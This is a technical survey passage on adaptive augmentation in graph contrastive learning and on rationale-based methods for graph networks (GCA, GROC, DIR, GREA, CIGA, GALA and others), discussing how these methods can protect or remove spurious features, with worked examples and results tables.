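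Dekel and Shamir gave the method a great deal of help in this experiment. They knew which two features were special, set their values accordingly, and used a budget that covered both. The test also deleted the copies rather than reversing them.

Dekel and colleagues later tested how the method uses redundancy. They built 40 noisy features from 3 underlying numbers. Without the noise, any three features would have been enough to determine the label. Their classifier withstood deletion much better than an SVM and about as well as the method of Globerson and Roweis, and did better than both when the adversary replaced features with random noise. On real data it significantly outperformed the SVM in every comparison except the one with noise on a tumour dataset that had only 10 features. It matched the method of Globerson and Roweis on tumour and spam data and beat it on two sets of handwritten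 digits, where neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. They say the approach requires redundancy, since a classifier can do without a feature only if others carry the same information.

That condition can do harm as well as good when the redundant features are spurious, because equal weights on one core feature and 100 spurious copies give the copies 99% of the total weight. Dense weights protect a classifier against losing a few features, but not against the failure of a large group that all depend on the same spurious correlation.

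The choice of values matters even more. When all pixels had the same value, an adversary with a small budget could ruin every classifier on one of the digit sets. Dekel and colleagues therefore set each pixel's value by its mutual information with the label, a measure of how much the pixel alone reveals about the label. They justify this by supposing that an engineer could install more reliable sensors for the important pixels. A shortcut has no comparable protection, but a strong one has high mutual information with the training label, so this rule would make it one of the hardest features for the adversary to delete. In the experiment with two copies of the label, the adversary could not have deleted either copy if each had a value above 20, and training would never have prepared the classifier for their loss.

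## Corrupting unimportant edges and attributes in a graph

Dekel and colleagues made the pixels that revealed most about the label the hardest to delete. GCA, a training method for graph data, also protects the parts it scores as important and mostly corrupts the rest. It bases these scores on position in the graph, so it can compute them without labels.

### Graphs and contrastive learning

A citation network is a graph in which each node is a paper and each edge is a citation. Nodes usually have attributes, such as the keywords a paper contains, and a common task is to predict each node's label, such as the paper's field.

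*Self-supervised Learning on Graphs* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) divides each layer of a graph neural network into two operations. Every node gathers its neighbours' current embeddings, which are lists of numbers describing them, and then uses these to update its own. After two layers, a node's embedding depends on everything within two steps of it. A spurious feature can therefore reach a node through its edges as well as through its own attributes.

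Contrastive learning trains such a network without labels. At each training step, the algorithm makes two corrupted copies of the graph, called views. The network learns to give a node similar embeddings in both views and to keep them different from the embeddings of all other nodes. It can only use information that remains in both views, so the choice of corruption largely determines what the embeddings contain. Afterwards, a simple classifier learns to predict the labels from the finished embeddings.

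### From centrality to a removal probability

In *Graph Contrastive Learning with Adaptive Augmentation*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2020) developed GCA from their earlier method GRACE, which removes every edge with the same probability and masks every attribute with the same probability. They argued that uniform removal sometimes destroys influential edges and makes the embeddings worse.

GCA first gives each node a centrality score, a measure of its influence in the network. Zhu and colleagues tried three such scores. Degree centrality is the number of edges at the node. Eigenvector centrality also considers who the neighbours are: a node's score is proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores, so an edge to a well-connected node counts for more. PageRank divides each node's influence among its edges. Its scores $\sigma$ satisfy

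$$\sigma = \alpha A D^{-1}\sigma + 1,$$

where the matrix $A$ records which nodes are neighbours, $D$ holds their degrees, and $\alpha = 0.85$. A node with 100 edges passes each neighbour 0.85% of its own score.

An edge's score $w_{uv}$ is the average centrality of the two nodes it joins. If edges have a direction, as citations do, GCA can instead use the centrality of the node the edge points to. Centralities such as degree can differ by orders of magnitude, so GCA takes the logarithm, $s_{uv} = \log w_{uv}$, and converts it into a removal probability:

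$$p_{uv} = \min\left(\frac{s_{\max} - s_{uv}}{s_{\max} - \bar s}\; p_e,\; p_\tau\right).$$

Here $s_{\max}$ and $\bar s$ are the highest and average log scores in the graph. The parameter $p_e$ is the average removal probability before the cut-off $p_\tau$, which limits each edge's probability so that no edge is removed almost every time.

Suppose three edges have centralities 2, 10 and 50, with $p_e = 0.3$ and $p_\tau = 0.7$. The natural logarithms of the centralities are 0.693, 2.303 and 3.912, and their average is 2.303. The weakest edge gets a probability of $(3.912 - 0.693)/(3.912 - 2.303) \times 0.3 = 0.6$. The middle edge gets 0.3 because its log score equals the average, and the strongest gets 0. Without the logarithm, the probabilities would be 0.49, 0.41 and 0, which would hardly distinguish the two weaker edges. The cut-off $p_\tau$ has no effect here, but with $p_e = 0.4$ it would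 lower the weakest edge's probability from 0.8 to 0.7.

Zhu and colleagues illustrated the scores on a well-known friendship network from a karate club that had split into two groups, each around a coach. Under all three centralities, edges around the coaches scored high and edges between peripheral members of different groups scored low.

Attributes get their scores from the nodes that carry them. If $x_{ui}$ is 1 when node $u$ has attribute $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\varphi(u)$ is the node's centrality, the attribute's weight is

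$$w_i = \sum_u x_{ui}\,\varphi(u).$$

For attributes with continuous values, GCA replaces $x_{ui}$ with its absolute value $|x_{ui}|$. GCA then takes logarithms and applies the same formula as for edges, with an overall rate $p_f$ in place of $p_e$. In a citation network, a keyword that appears in many influential papers gets a high weight, so GCA rarely masks it.

In each view, GCA applies one keyword mask to the whole graph, so masking a keyword removes it from every paper and the network can't recover it from neighbouring papers. Shared noise worked on a hundred copies of a cue, where independent noise failed, for the same reason. But GCA masks each keyword independently of the others, so a second keyword carrying the same information often remains.

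The two views usually have different corruption rates. Call the embeddings of node $i$ in the two views $u_i$ and $v_i$. The objective for that node is

$$\ell(u_i,v_i)=\log\frac{e^{\theta(u_i,v_i)/\tau}}{e^{\theta(u_i,v_i)/\tau}+\sum_{k\neq i}e^{\theta(u_i,v_k)/\tau}+\sum_{k\neq i}e^{\theta(u_i,u_k)/\tau}} .$$

The function $\theta$ passes both embeddings through a small extra network and measures their similarity on a scale from $-1$ to 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect $\ell$. The first sum runs over all other nodes in the opposite view, and the second over those in the same view. Training maximizes the average of $\ell(u_i,v_i)$ and $\ell(v_i,u_i)$ over all nodes.

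Suppose a graph has only two nodes and $\tau = 0.5$. If a node's two embeddings have a similarity of 0.9 and its similarity to the other node is 0.1 in each view, the fraction is 0.71 and its logarithm is $-0.34$. If the network does not distinguish the nodes and all the similarities are 0.9, the fraction falls to one third and its logarithm to $-1.10$. An attribute masked in one view does not help match the two embeddings, so the objective favours embeddings that rely on attributes GCA seldom masks.

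### What the centrality scores added

Zhu and colleagues tested GCA on five networks. Wiki-CS links Wikipedia articles about computer science by their hyperlinks, and each article is labeled with its branch of computer science. The two Amazon networks link products often bought together, labeled by product category. The two Coauthor networks link researchers who have written papers together, labeled by main field. The table gives the percentage of test nodes classified correctly, averaged over 20 runs, with GCA using degree as its centrality measure.

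| Network | Uniform corruption | Attributes by centrality | Edges by centrality | Both by centrality | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-CS | 78.19 | 78.23 | 78.25 | 78.30 | 0.11 |
| Amazon-Computers | 86.25 | 86.72 | 87.66 | 87.85 | 1.60 |
| Amazon-Photo | 92.15 | 92.20 | 92.23 | 92.49 | 0.34 |
| Coauthor-CS | 92.93 | 93.07 | 93.02 | 93.10 | 0.17 |
| Coauthor-Physics | 95.26 | 95.59 | 95.54 | 95.68 | 0.42 |

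Adaptive corruption improved accuracy on every dataset, but the gain exceeded half a percentage point only on Amazon-Computers, where most of it came from the edge scores. On Wiki-CS, Amazon-Photo and Coauthor-CS, changing the centrality measure altered accuracy by about as much as replacing uniform with adaptive corruption did. Contrastive learning with uniform corruption beat a standard graph network trained with labels by a full point on Wiki-CS, and the centrality scores added a tenth of a point, so most of GCA's strength on that dataset came from contrastive learning itself.

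The training and test nodes in each experiment come from the same graph, so a spurious attribute that predicts the training labels very probably predicts the test labels too. The experiments therefore measure node classification accuracy but provide no evidence about whether the model relies on spurious features.

### How a spurious keyword gets protected

An invented example shows how GCA can favour the wrong feature. Suppose the task is to recognize medical papers in a citation network. One publisher's name appears in 200 heavily cited papers, and in this collection the publisher happens to specialize in medicine. The name is a spurious feature because the publisher could expand into physics. Two medical terms are core features, but they appear in papers with fewer citations. If these are the only three keywords and $p_f$ is 0.3 for both views, GCA treats them as follows.

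| Keyword | Papers containing it | Average degree | Weight | Masking probability | Intact in both views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's name | 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 0 | 100% |
| "Insulin" | 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.3 | 49% |
| "Glucagon" | 40 | 10 | 400 | 0.6 | 16% |

GCA never masks the publisher's name, so the network can always use it to match papers across views. The medical terms are less reliable for matching because they are sometimes masked. A classifier is later trained on embeddings that represent the publisher's name well, and the name predicts the training labels. In this case, uniform masking would at least hide all three keywords equally often.

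The highest-scoring attribute is never masked, whatever it is. An attribute's score is a sum over nodes, so it grows with the number of nodes that have the attribute. A word that appears in every paper would therefore rank at the top, even though it doesn't distinguish any of them. Reversing the scores would mask the publisher's name, but it would also mask core terms that influential papers use. A node's position in the network doesn't indicate whether its attributes will keep predicting the label elsewhere.

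One could test this directly by planting a keyword in well-connected nodes, making it agree with the label in training and disagree in testing, and comparing GCA with uniform corruption. GCA should do worse if the argument above is right, although how much worse would depend on how many core attributes the same nodes have.

Scoring edges by centrality can also protect edges that are easy to manipulate. Suppose someone adds a citation to a famous medical paper to make an obscure paper look medical. If the obscure paper now has degree 2 and the famous one degree 98, the new edge scores 50, the same as the edge that GCA never removed in the first example. GCA would remove a genuine citation between two papers of degree 2 60% of the time.

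### Using gradients to choose the corruption

*Towards Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (Jovanović, Faber et al., 2021) instead scores edges by their effect on the model. Its method, GROC, first masks attributes at random and runs the network once to find the gradient of the loss at each edge, which estimates how the loss would change if the edge became slightly stronger. It then removes the edges with the lowest gradients, since these do most to keep the loss down, and inserts absent edges with the highest gradients, since these would raise it most. GROC therefore corrupts the edges that the current model relies on most, whereas GCA spares the edges it scores as important.

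A large graph has too many absent edges to try them all, so GROC works on ten nodes at a time and considers adding only edges that would join one of them to the neighborhood of another. During the trial run, it gives these candidate edges very small weights so they barely affect the result.

Jovanović and colleagues tested the trained networks with Nettack, an attack that makes a limited number of changes to a graph to make the network misclassify a chosen node. These are their results on Cora, a citation network. Accuracy under attack was measured on 40 test nodes, including the ten easiest and the ten hardest to attack, so it is not directly comparable with ordinary accuracy.

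| Method | Ordinary accuracy | After one change | After five changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE, uniform removal | 81.6% | 63.0% | 23.5% |
| GCA, removal by degree | 82.4% | 63.5% | 23.5% |
| GRACE with removal by gradient | 82.4% | 65.5% | 27.5% |
| GROC, removal and insertion by gradient | 77.0% | 69.0% | 37.5% |

GCA was about as vulnerable as uniform corruption, both on Cora and on the four other graphs tested. Much of GROC's advantage on Cora came from inserting edges during training, which neither GRACE nor GCA does, because Nettack relies heavily on insertion. After five changes, GROC led GCA by 3.6 points on Wiki-CS but only one point on the Citeseer citation network, and the two tied on Amazon-Photo. GROC also took about ten times as long to train, and its ordinary accuracy on Cora was 5.4 points lower than GCA's. The experiments were preliminary and used a single kind of attack.

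*On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (2023) gives similar results for GCA under a different attack on the edges. On three citation networks, random changes to edges cut GCA's accuracy by only 1% to 3% of its original value, but the attack cut it by 22% to 28%. DGI, an older contrastive method that corrupts a graph by shuffling attributes among the nodes, lost only 5% to 9% of its accuracy under the same attack.

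Gradients can also guide changes to attributes. FLAG, which Kong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs*, developed for training with labels, adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the node attributes and leaves the edges alone. It starts from small random noise and repeatedly moves in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L\big).$$

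FLAG uses three gradients per training step and trains the network on the perturbed graph at each stage, which exposes it to perturbations of several sizes. One calculation gives the gradients for both $\delta$ and the network's weights, which saves time. Kong and colleagues found that larger perturbations on unlabelled nodes could also help.

The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so each step moves every attribute of a node by the same amount $\alpha$, however much the model relies on it. FLAG therefore adapts the direction of the corruption to the model, but keeps its strength almost uniform. It is a form of adversarial training meant to improve ordinary accuracy, and its perturbations are small enough that a strong spurious keyword would usually remain recognizable.

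On a large network of products, FLAG raised the accuracy of one graph neural network from 79.45% to 81.76%. Most of the other gains in node classification were under one point. On a network of proteins that has no node attributes, FLAG reduced the performance of two of three models, by 0.8 and 1.1 points. Kong and colleagues think the effect depends on whether the attributes are discrete, like keywords, or continuous.

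### Retraining without each attribute

*Features Based Adaptive Augmentation for Graph Contrastive Learning* (Ali and Li, 2022) measured an attribute's importance by its influence on the final task. Its method, FebAA, sets one attribute to zero throughout the graph, trains a model and records its performance. It repeats this for every attribute, averages the results over three rounds and ranks the attributes. It then preserves the most influential ones and masks only among the rest. Ranking the 8,415 attributes in Coauthor-Physics takes 25,245 short training runs.

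Ali and Li added FebAA to BGRL, a method that learns from two views without comparing a node with other nodes. They also tried preserving randomly chosen attributes, which serves as a control.

| Network | BGRL with uniform masking | Preserved set chosen at random | Preserved set chosen by influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-CS | 79.98 | 80.32 | 80.59 |
| Amazon-Computers | 90.34 | 90.55 | 91.08 |
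| Amazon-Photo | 93.17 | 93.43 | 93.77 |
| Coauthor-CS | 93.31 | 93.44 | 93.62 |
| Coauthor-Physics | 95.73 | 95.81 | 95.89 |

Choosing at random which attributes to keep intact gave between about a quarter and just over half of the improvement, depending on the network. Keeping some attributes intact throughout training therefore seems to help, whichever ones they are. Choosing them by influence score added another 0.08 to 0.53 points. Ali and Li ask whether the ranking found the truly important attributes.

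FebAA would preserve a single strong shortcut even more reliably than GCA, because removing it would hurt accuracy on data where the shortcut still works. But if two publisher keywords are redundant shortcuts that always occur together, both rank as unimportant, like the hundred copies tested one at a time, and become candidates for masking. FebAA masks them independently, though, so one often remains.

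### Learning which edges to drop

The corruption can also come from a second network trained alongside the first. AD-GCL, which Suresh and colleagues published in 2021, trains a small network adversarially to decide which edges to drop. Scafarto, Ciortan and colleagues (2023), in *Augment to Interpret*, built on this approach to make embeddings easier to explain. Their method, INGENIOUS, calculates a probability $p$ of keeping each edge from the embeddings of its two nodes, then adds noise to turn it into a weight:

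$$w = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\mathrm{logit}(p) + \log a - \log(1-a)}{\tau}\right).$$

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, logit is its inverse, and $a$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If $p = 0.9$ and $\tau = 1$, then $a = 0.5$ gives a weight of 0.9 and $a = 0.1$ gives a weight of 0.5. Gradients can pass through the edge selection because each edge gets a weight between 0 and 1 instead of being strictly kept or dropped.

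INGENIOUS makes two views this way and a third with the reversed weights $1 - w$. Training brings the first two together, pushes the third away from them, and penalizes the selector for keeping too many edges. The weights on the intact graph then serve as importance scores, which measure how much each edge contributes to the embedding.

In an early experiment, Scafarto and colleagues also had the method learn weights for node attributes. They added 20% noisy attributes to a collection of molecules, and these received lower weights on average. This is encouraging for removing noise, but the added attributes were not designed to predict the label. A planted shortcut would be a harder test, because learning it would help the model predict the label.

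Another of Scafarto and colleagues' data sets, SPMotifs.5, comes closer to such a test. Each graph consists of a small motif, which determines the label, attached to a larger base graph, which correlates with the label in training. AD-GCL reached 33.7% accuracy and INGENIOUS 36.3%, while guessing among the three classes would give 33.3%. Scafarto and colleagues also measured how often INGENIOUS gave a motif edge a higher weight than an edge outside the motif. It did so 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 96% for INGENIOUS on a simpler artificial data set.

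A method trained without labels cannot learn that the motif matters more than the base graph. GSAT, which uses labels to search for the label-relevant subgraph, was better at finding motif edges, with a score of 0.90, but its classification accuracy was still only 39.3%.

Scafarto and colleagues also point out a problem with methods that use both intact and corrupted graphs. Many networks contain batch normalization, which rescales signals by their average and spread. A graph with most of its edges missing produces different averages from an intact one. If the network stores a single set of averages for both, the rescaling at test time suits neither. In a preliminary experiment with one random seed, storing separate averages greatly improved GSAT's accuracy when many edges were removed. Some of the differences between corruption methods may therefore come from this mismatch.

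ADEdgeDrop trains its edge selector on yet another idea of importance. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ADEdgeDrop*, assume that an edge deserves to stay if its two nodes have similar attributes. They compute the similarity as

$$\mathrm{sim}_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

and mark the edge for keeping if the result is at least a threshold $\mu$. A second graph network learns to predict these marks from a line graph, in which every edge of the original becomes a node and edges that meet become neighbours. The main network then trains only on the edges that the predictor keeps.

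"Adversarial" in the method's name refers to small worst-case changes to the predictor's outputs during training, not to an attack on the graph. Removing these changes from the method reduced accuracy from 50.1% to 36.8% on a network of Wikipedia pages about chameleons, but by at most about two points on the other seven data sets.

With a standard graph network, ADEdgeDrop beat random edge dropping on all eight data sets, by 0.3 to 3.1 points. Chen and colleagues also permanently removed the same number of edges from each graph, either with ADEdgeDrop or at random, and trained new networks on the resulting graphs. The networks trained on ADEdgeDrop's graphs did better on every data set. On ACM, a network of research papers, removing 69.7% of the edges with ADEdgeDrop raised accuracy from 87.8% to 88.9%, while removing as many at random lowered it to 85.1%. On five of the eight data sets,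 however, the complete graph gave the best result.

These experiments are better evidence than the GCA ablation that a score can identify dispensable edges, but they don't show that it identifies spurious ones. If two linked papers share a publisher's name, that spurious attribute makes them more similar, so the edge between them is more likely to be kept. The edge then spreads the attribute to both papers' embeddings.

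### Adaptive and uniform corruption compared

Some later comparisons weaken the case for GCA's importance scores. Ali and Li list accuracies of 80.14% on Wiki-CS and 89.53% on Amazon-Computers for GRACE, which corrupts uniformly. Zhu and colleagues obtained 78.19% and 86.25% with their own uniform version, which they describe as equivalent to GRACE. Implementation and tuning thus changed accuracy by two to three points, more than the 0.11 and 1.60 points that GCA gained by adapting the corruption. In Ali and Li's list, GRACE outperforms GCA on Wiki-CS and both Amazon networks, while GCA does better on Coauthor-CS.

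According to *Data-Driven Self-Supervised Graph Representation Learning* (2024), the relative benefit of different graph corruptions is unclear, and little is known about which ones suit which tasks. The benefit also depends on the learning method. Cuzin-Rambaud, Lefort and Cazabet (2026) report in *Instance Discrimination for Link Prediction* that the developers of BGRL saw no improvement from GCA's kind of corruption. When Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues re-examined this for the task of predicting missing edges, they found that well-chosen adaptive corruption does help BGRL. They conclude that performance on this task depends mainly on the choice of corruption.

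Their own proposal treats every edge as unreliable. They argue that which pupils become friends in a school depends on accidents, such as who sat together in the first week, but that most friendships form within a class. They therefore use a standard algorithm to find communities in the graph, then generate new graphs with similar numbers of edges within and between communities but different individual edges. This corruption teaches the network to ignore accidental friendships. But it would also preserve a spurious feature that a whole community shares, such as the publisher's name in a cluster of papers that cite one another.

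Uniform corruption is also still being developed. *RADE* (2026) adds random edges as well as dropping them, and its tests on eight node-classification data sets leave out other safeguards against overfitting, such as dropout and weight penalties, to isolate the effect of the corruption. This is useful because those safeguards could hide a benefit from better-chosen edges or produce a similar one. As of 2026, adaptive corruption has raised accuracy in several settings, but no single score has proved best across tasks and learning methods. Except for SPMotifs.5, the accuracy tests in these comparisons keep the links between features and labels the same as in training, so a method could do well by protecting a shortcut.

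## Finding the label-relevant part of a graph and replacing the rest

A second strategy uses the labels to learn which part of a graph to protect, whereas centrality scores protect whatever is prominent in the graph, whether or not it determines the label. A network divides each training graph into a label-relevant subgraph and a remainder, then combines the subgraph with remainders from other graphs and gives each result the subgraph's original label. If the split is right, the new remainders carry no information about that label, so using them does not help the classifier. In a molecule, the label-relevant subgraph might be a functional group, a small cluster of atoms that gives the molecule a property, and the remainder might be the carbon scaffold around it.

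This method replaces everything outside the label-relevant part of the graph at once. If a graph contains a hundred copies of a spurious cue, the method removes them all together, which independent masking could not do, but only if the split places every copy outside the label-relevant part.

### How DIR learns the split

In *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) developed a method called DIR. A first graph network computes an embedding $z_i$ for every node and gives the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ the importance score

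$$M_{ij} = \mathrm{sigmoid}(z_i^\top z_j).$$

An edge's score is the network's current estimate of how relevant that edge is to the label. DIR puts the highest-scoring edges, a fixed share $r$ of the total, in the label-relevant subgraph. The other edges form the remainder.

DIR does not glue pieces of different graphs together. A second network processes the two parts separately, and two classifiers turn the results into class scores, $\hat y_c$ for the label-relevant subgraph and $\hat y_s$ for the remainder. To imitate a swap, DIR takes $\hat y_c$ from one graph and $\hat y_s$ from another and multiplies them class by class:

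$$\hat y = \hat y_c \odot \mathrm{sigmoid}(\hat y_s).$$

It compares the result with the label of the graph that supplied $\hat y_c$. If $R_s$ is the average loss over the training graphs when they all receive the same remainder $s$, DIR minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_s[R_s] + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_s[R_s].$$

The first term is the average loss over all swapped remainders. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes a model whose loss depends on which remainder it receives. A separate loss trains the remainder's classifier to predict the label from the remainder alone, without updating the rest of the model. At test time, DIR uses only $\hat y_c$.

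### A benchmark with a planted motif

Wu and colleagues tested DIR on Spurious-Motif, a collection of 18,000 artificial graphs, half of them for training. As in SPMotifs.5, the motif determines the label. The motif is a cycle, a house or a crane, and the base is a tree, a ladder or a wheel. In training, each motif has its matching base with probability $b$ and each of the other two bases with probability $(1-b)/2$. The test set pairs motifs and bases at random, and its graphs are much larger, with 89 nodes on average instead of 25.

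Multiplying the scores makes DIR learn more from examples that break the usual pattern. If houses usually come with trees, the remainder's classifier learns to predict "house" from trees. For a house on a tree, this raises the joint score for the correct label and lowers the loss, so the example has little effect on training. For a house on a wheel, the classifier gives another label a higher score, which raises the loss, so the example has more effect.

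The table gives test accuracy in percent. Guessing would give 33.3%.

| Method | No bias | $b = 0.5$ | $b = 0.7$ | $b = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.0 | 39.7 | 38.9 | 33.6 |
| DIR without the variance term | 45.9 | 43.8 | 42.7 | 37.1 |
| DIR | 47.0 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

DIR beat ERM by four to six points, and more than half of that gain remained without the variance term. But at $b = 0.9$, DIR misclassified six graphs in ten. On average, only about one of the five edges it scored highest in a graph belonged to the motif.

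Selecting a fixed share of edges may explain part of the low accuracy. Wu and colleagues set $r$ to 0.25, which selects about 9 of the 35 edges in an average training graph but about 33 of the 131 edges in an average test graph. A house has only six edges, so even with a perfect ranking, most of the edges selected at test time would come from the base.

They also stopped training based on accuracy on a validation set without the spurious link, which helped DIR in the same way that the balanced validation set helps on Waterbirds.

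DIR did worse in a later comparison. In *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran it on Spurious-Motif data with their own choice of network. At $b = 0.9$, ERM reached 49.6% and DIR 41.9%, although DIR's results varied by about nine points between runs.

### Swapping embeddings instead of predictions

GREA, which Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Graph Rationalization with Environment-based Augmentations*, swaps the remainders at an earlier stage. It gives each node $v$ a mask $m_v$ between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the node belongs to the label-relevant subgraph. A second network computes node embeddings $h_v$ on the intact graph, and GREA divides their sum into two parts:

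$$h^{(r)} = \sum_v m_v h_v, \qquad h^{(e)} = \sum_v (1-m_v)\,h_v .$$

To give graph $i$ the remainder of graph $j$, GREA adds $h_i^{(r)}$ and $h_j^{(e)}$ and trains the classifier to predict the label of graph $i$. It does this for every pair in a batch, which is much cheaper than building and processing the combined graphs. The loss for training the mask is

$$L_{\text{rem}} + \alpha L_{\text{rep}} + \beta\,\Big|\frac{1}{N}\sum_v m_v - \gamma\Big| .$$

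Here $L_{\text{rem}}$ is the loss with the remainder removed, and $L_{\text{rep}}$ is the average loss over the replacements. The last term keeps the average mask value over the graph's $N$ nodes near a chosen size $\gamma$. Without it, the mask could include the whole graph.

Liu and colleagues tested GREA on seven data sets of molecules and four of polymers. Replacement did better than removal alone on all eleven. The largest gain was in predicting how easily oxygen passes through a polymer, where the data set had only 595 examples. With one type of graph network, the share of variance explained rose from 0.40 to 0.93. This is strong evidence that replacement helps when data are scarce, but weaker evidence about shortcuts, because Liu and colleagues split the polymers into training and test sets at random, so any accidental cue would work in both.

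Swapping embeddings can also leave traces of the original remainder. The second network processes the intact graph, so the embedding of a node in a house already contains information about the tree next to the house, and this information stays in $h^{(r)}$ after the swap. The soft mask causes another leak. If 80 nodes of a base each have a mask of 0.1, they contribute as much to $h^{(r)}$ as eight fully included nodes, and a house has only five nodes.

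### When the mask selects the spurious part

These methods learn the mask from the same data that contain the shortcut. If the mask selects the shortcut as label-relevant, replacing the rest of the graph will corrupt the core feature.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) analyze this kind of replacement in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* Their example has two possible labels, and each graph consists of a core piece and a spurious piece. Suppose the core piece agrees with the label in 75% of training graphs and the spurious piece in 85%. With the correct split, replacement lowers the spurious piece's agreement to 50%, which is chance. With the reversed split, the spurious piece still agrees with the label 85% of the time, and the core piece's agreement falls to 50%. In an equal mixture of original graphs and graphs swapped this way, the core piece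 would agree 62.5% of the time and the spurious piece 85%, so replacement would have increased the spurious piece's advantage as a predictor of the label.

DIR's variance penalty doesn't prevent this. If the classes are balanced, a classifier that uses only the spurious piece has the same average loss whichever core piece it receives, so its variance is zero too. Only the average loss can favour the correct split, and only if the core piece predicts the label better than the spurious piece. This is true in Spurious-Motif at $b = 0.9$, where the motif always predicts the label correctly and the base does so 90% of the time. The network may still learn the base first. Wu and colleagues observed that DIR's selected subgraphs changed mostly early in training and very little afterwards, so an early mistake could persist.

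Chen, Bian and colleagues tested the argument on graphs with three classes, varying how reliably each piece indicated the label. The table gives test accuracy in percent and includes two methods, CIGA and GALA, that choose the label-relevant part differently.

| Reliability of core / spurious piece | ERM | GREA | CIGA | GALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 60% | 77.3 | 82.9 | 84.0 | 84.3 |
| 80% / 70% | 75.7 | 82.7 | 83.2 | 83.7 |
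| 80% / 90% | 51.4 | 50.3 | 57.9 | 76.4 |
| 70% / 90% | 42.7 | 39.0 | 43.6 | 72.5 |

GREA helped only against weak shortcuts. It beat ERM by five to seven points when the core piece was more reliable than the spurious piece, but did slightly worse than ERM when the spurious piece was more reliable.

### What would identify the right part

Every reply to this objection adds an assumption about how core and spurious parts differ. Wu and colleagues prove that DIR's objective identifies the label-relevant subgraph if exactly one subgraph, once known, leaves the rest of the graph uninformative about the label under every distribution the model might encounter. The rest of the graph also must not influence the label-relevant subgraph, and the two must be separable. They are inseparable in one of the paper's examples, where several houses are joined in a ring or a line and the arrangement is the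 spurious feature, because cutting the ring apart would also damage the houses.

The requirement of a single label-relevant subgraph also may not hold, because several subgraphs can each be enough to identify the label. For example, the triangle in a house's roof is enough to distinguish the house from a cycle, so both the triangle and the whole house qualify. Wu and colleagues prefer the smallest qualifying subgraph, but in practice they fix its size because searching for the smallest would take too long.

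CIGA, the method of Chen, Zhang and colleagues, compares graphs that have the same label. It uses contrastive learning to make the selected subgraphs similar within a class and different between classes. If all the graphs labeled "house" contain the same motif on various bases, selecting the motif makes them most alike. This requires

$$H(C\mid Y) \le H(S\mid Y),$$

where $H(C\mid Y)$ measures how much the core part $C$ still varies once the label $Y$ is known, and $H(S\mid Y)$ does the same for the spurious part $S$. A second version of CIGA drops the requirement of a known subgraph size. It trains the remainder to predict the label as well, though no better than the selected part, which encourages stray spurious pieces to return to the remainder.

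This second version reached 63.4% on the planted motifs at $b = 0.9$, where ERM had 49.6%. The motif determines the label in those graphs, so CIGA's assumption holds. The assumption fails in the graphs where the spurious piece was more reliable, because the spurious pieces are the more uniform part of each class. CIGA gained only one to six points over ERM on these graphs.

GALA, from Chen, Bian and colleagues, handles this case by first training an assistant model with ERM, which tends to learn the stronger cue. If that cue is the tree, the assistant classifies houses on trees correctly and houses on other bases incorrectly. GALA then trains the mask to select subgraphs that are similar across these two groups when the label is the same, which in this example means selecting the house. This raised accuracy to 72.5%, compared with 43.6% for CIGA.

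Chen, Bian and colleagues also prove that every method needs some assumption. Suppose a core piece disagrees with the label 20% of the time in data from each of two laboratories, while a spurious piece disagrees 10% of the time in data from one and 30% in data from the other. If we know which laboratory supplied each graph, we can identify the core piece by its constant rate. But if equal amounts of data from each laboratory are pooled without that record, both pieces disagree 20% of the time. Swapping which piece is core would then produce the same data, so an algorithm that succeeds in one case must fail in the other.

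They therefore require that each spurious piece's link to the label vary somewhere in the training data, and that the core and spurious pieces differ in how strongly they predict the label. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. For example, piece A might disagree with the label in 20% of the pooled graphs and piece B in 10%, independently of each other given the label. If A is the core piece, its rate could be 20% in both laboratories, while B's is 5% in one and 15% in the other. If B is the core piece, its rate could be 10% in both, while A's is 15% in one and 25% in the other. Both cases meet both requirements and give identical pooled data.

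GALA's proof also requires that the spurious pieces in the assistant's two groups share no information once the label is known, and it assumes that the size of the core piece is known. If A and B are the same size, the proof's conditions can hold in at most one of the two cases, and the pooled data cannot show which. The experiments include a core piece that is 80% reliable with a spurious piece that is 90% reliable, but they don't test the same pieces with their roles exchanged.

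On real data, the size of GALA's gains depended on the shortcut. It beat ERM by 0.8 to 3.8 points on six data sets for predicting how drugs bind to their targets. On graphs made from images of handwritten digits with a misleading colour, it raised accuracy from 21.6% to 68.9%.

*Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information*, by Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta (2025), refines the objective. It divides the information that two parts of a graph provide about the label into what only one part provides, what both provide, and what appears only when they are combined. CIGA's second version maximizes all the information the remainder provides about the label, including what the remainder alone provides. Halder and colleagues argue that this can make the split worse, since a spurious part may provide no information about the label that the other part lacks. Their method, RIG,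 maximizes only the information that both parts provide.

RIG alternates between two steps. The first holds the mask fixed and trains a network to predict the label from the remainder, while requiring the network's output to match one computed from the selected subgraph. This estimates the shared information. The second holds the networks from the first step fixed and adjusts the mask and the main classifier.

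In Halder and colleagues' runs, RIG reached 65.6% and GALA 64.4% on the graphs with a 70% reliable core piece and a 90% reliable spurious one. Both results varied by more than four points between runs, so the difference is small compared with that variation. GALA's score was eight points below the one Chen, Bian and colleagues reported for this setting. RIG forms its groups with the same kind of assistant as GALA, so it has the same problem of deciding which cue the assistant has learned.

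### Remainders that never appeared in training

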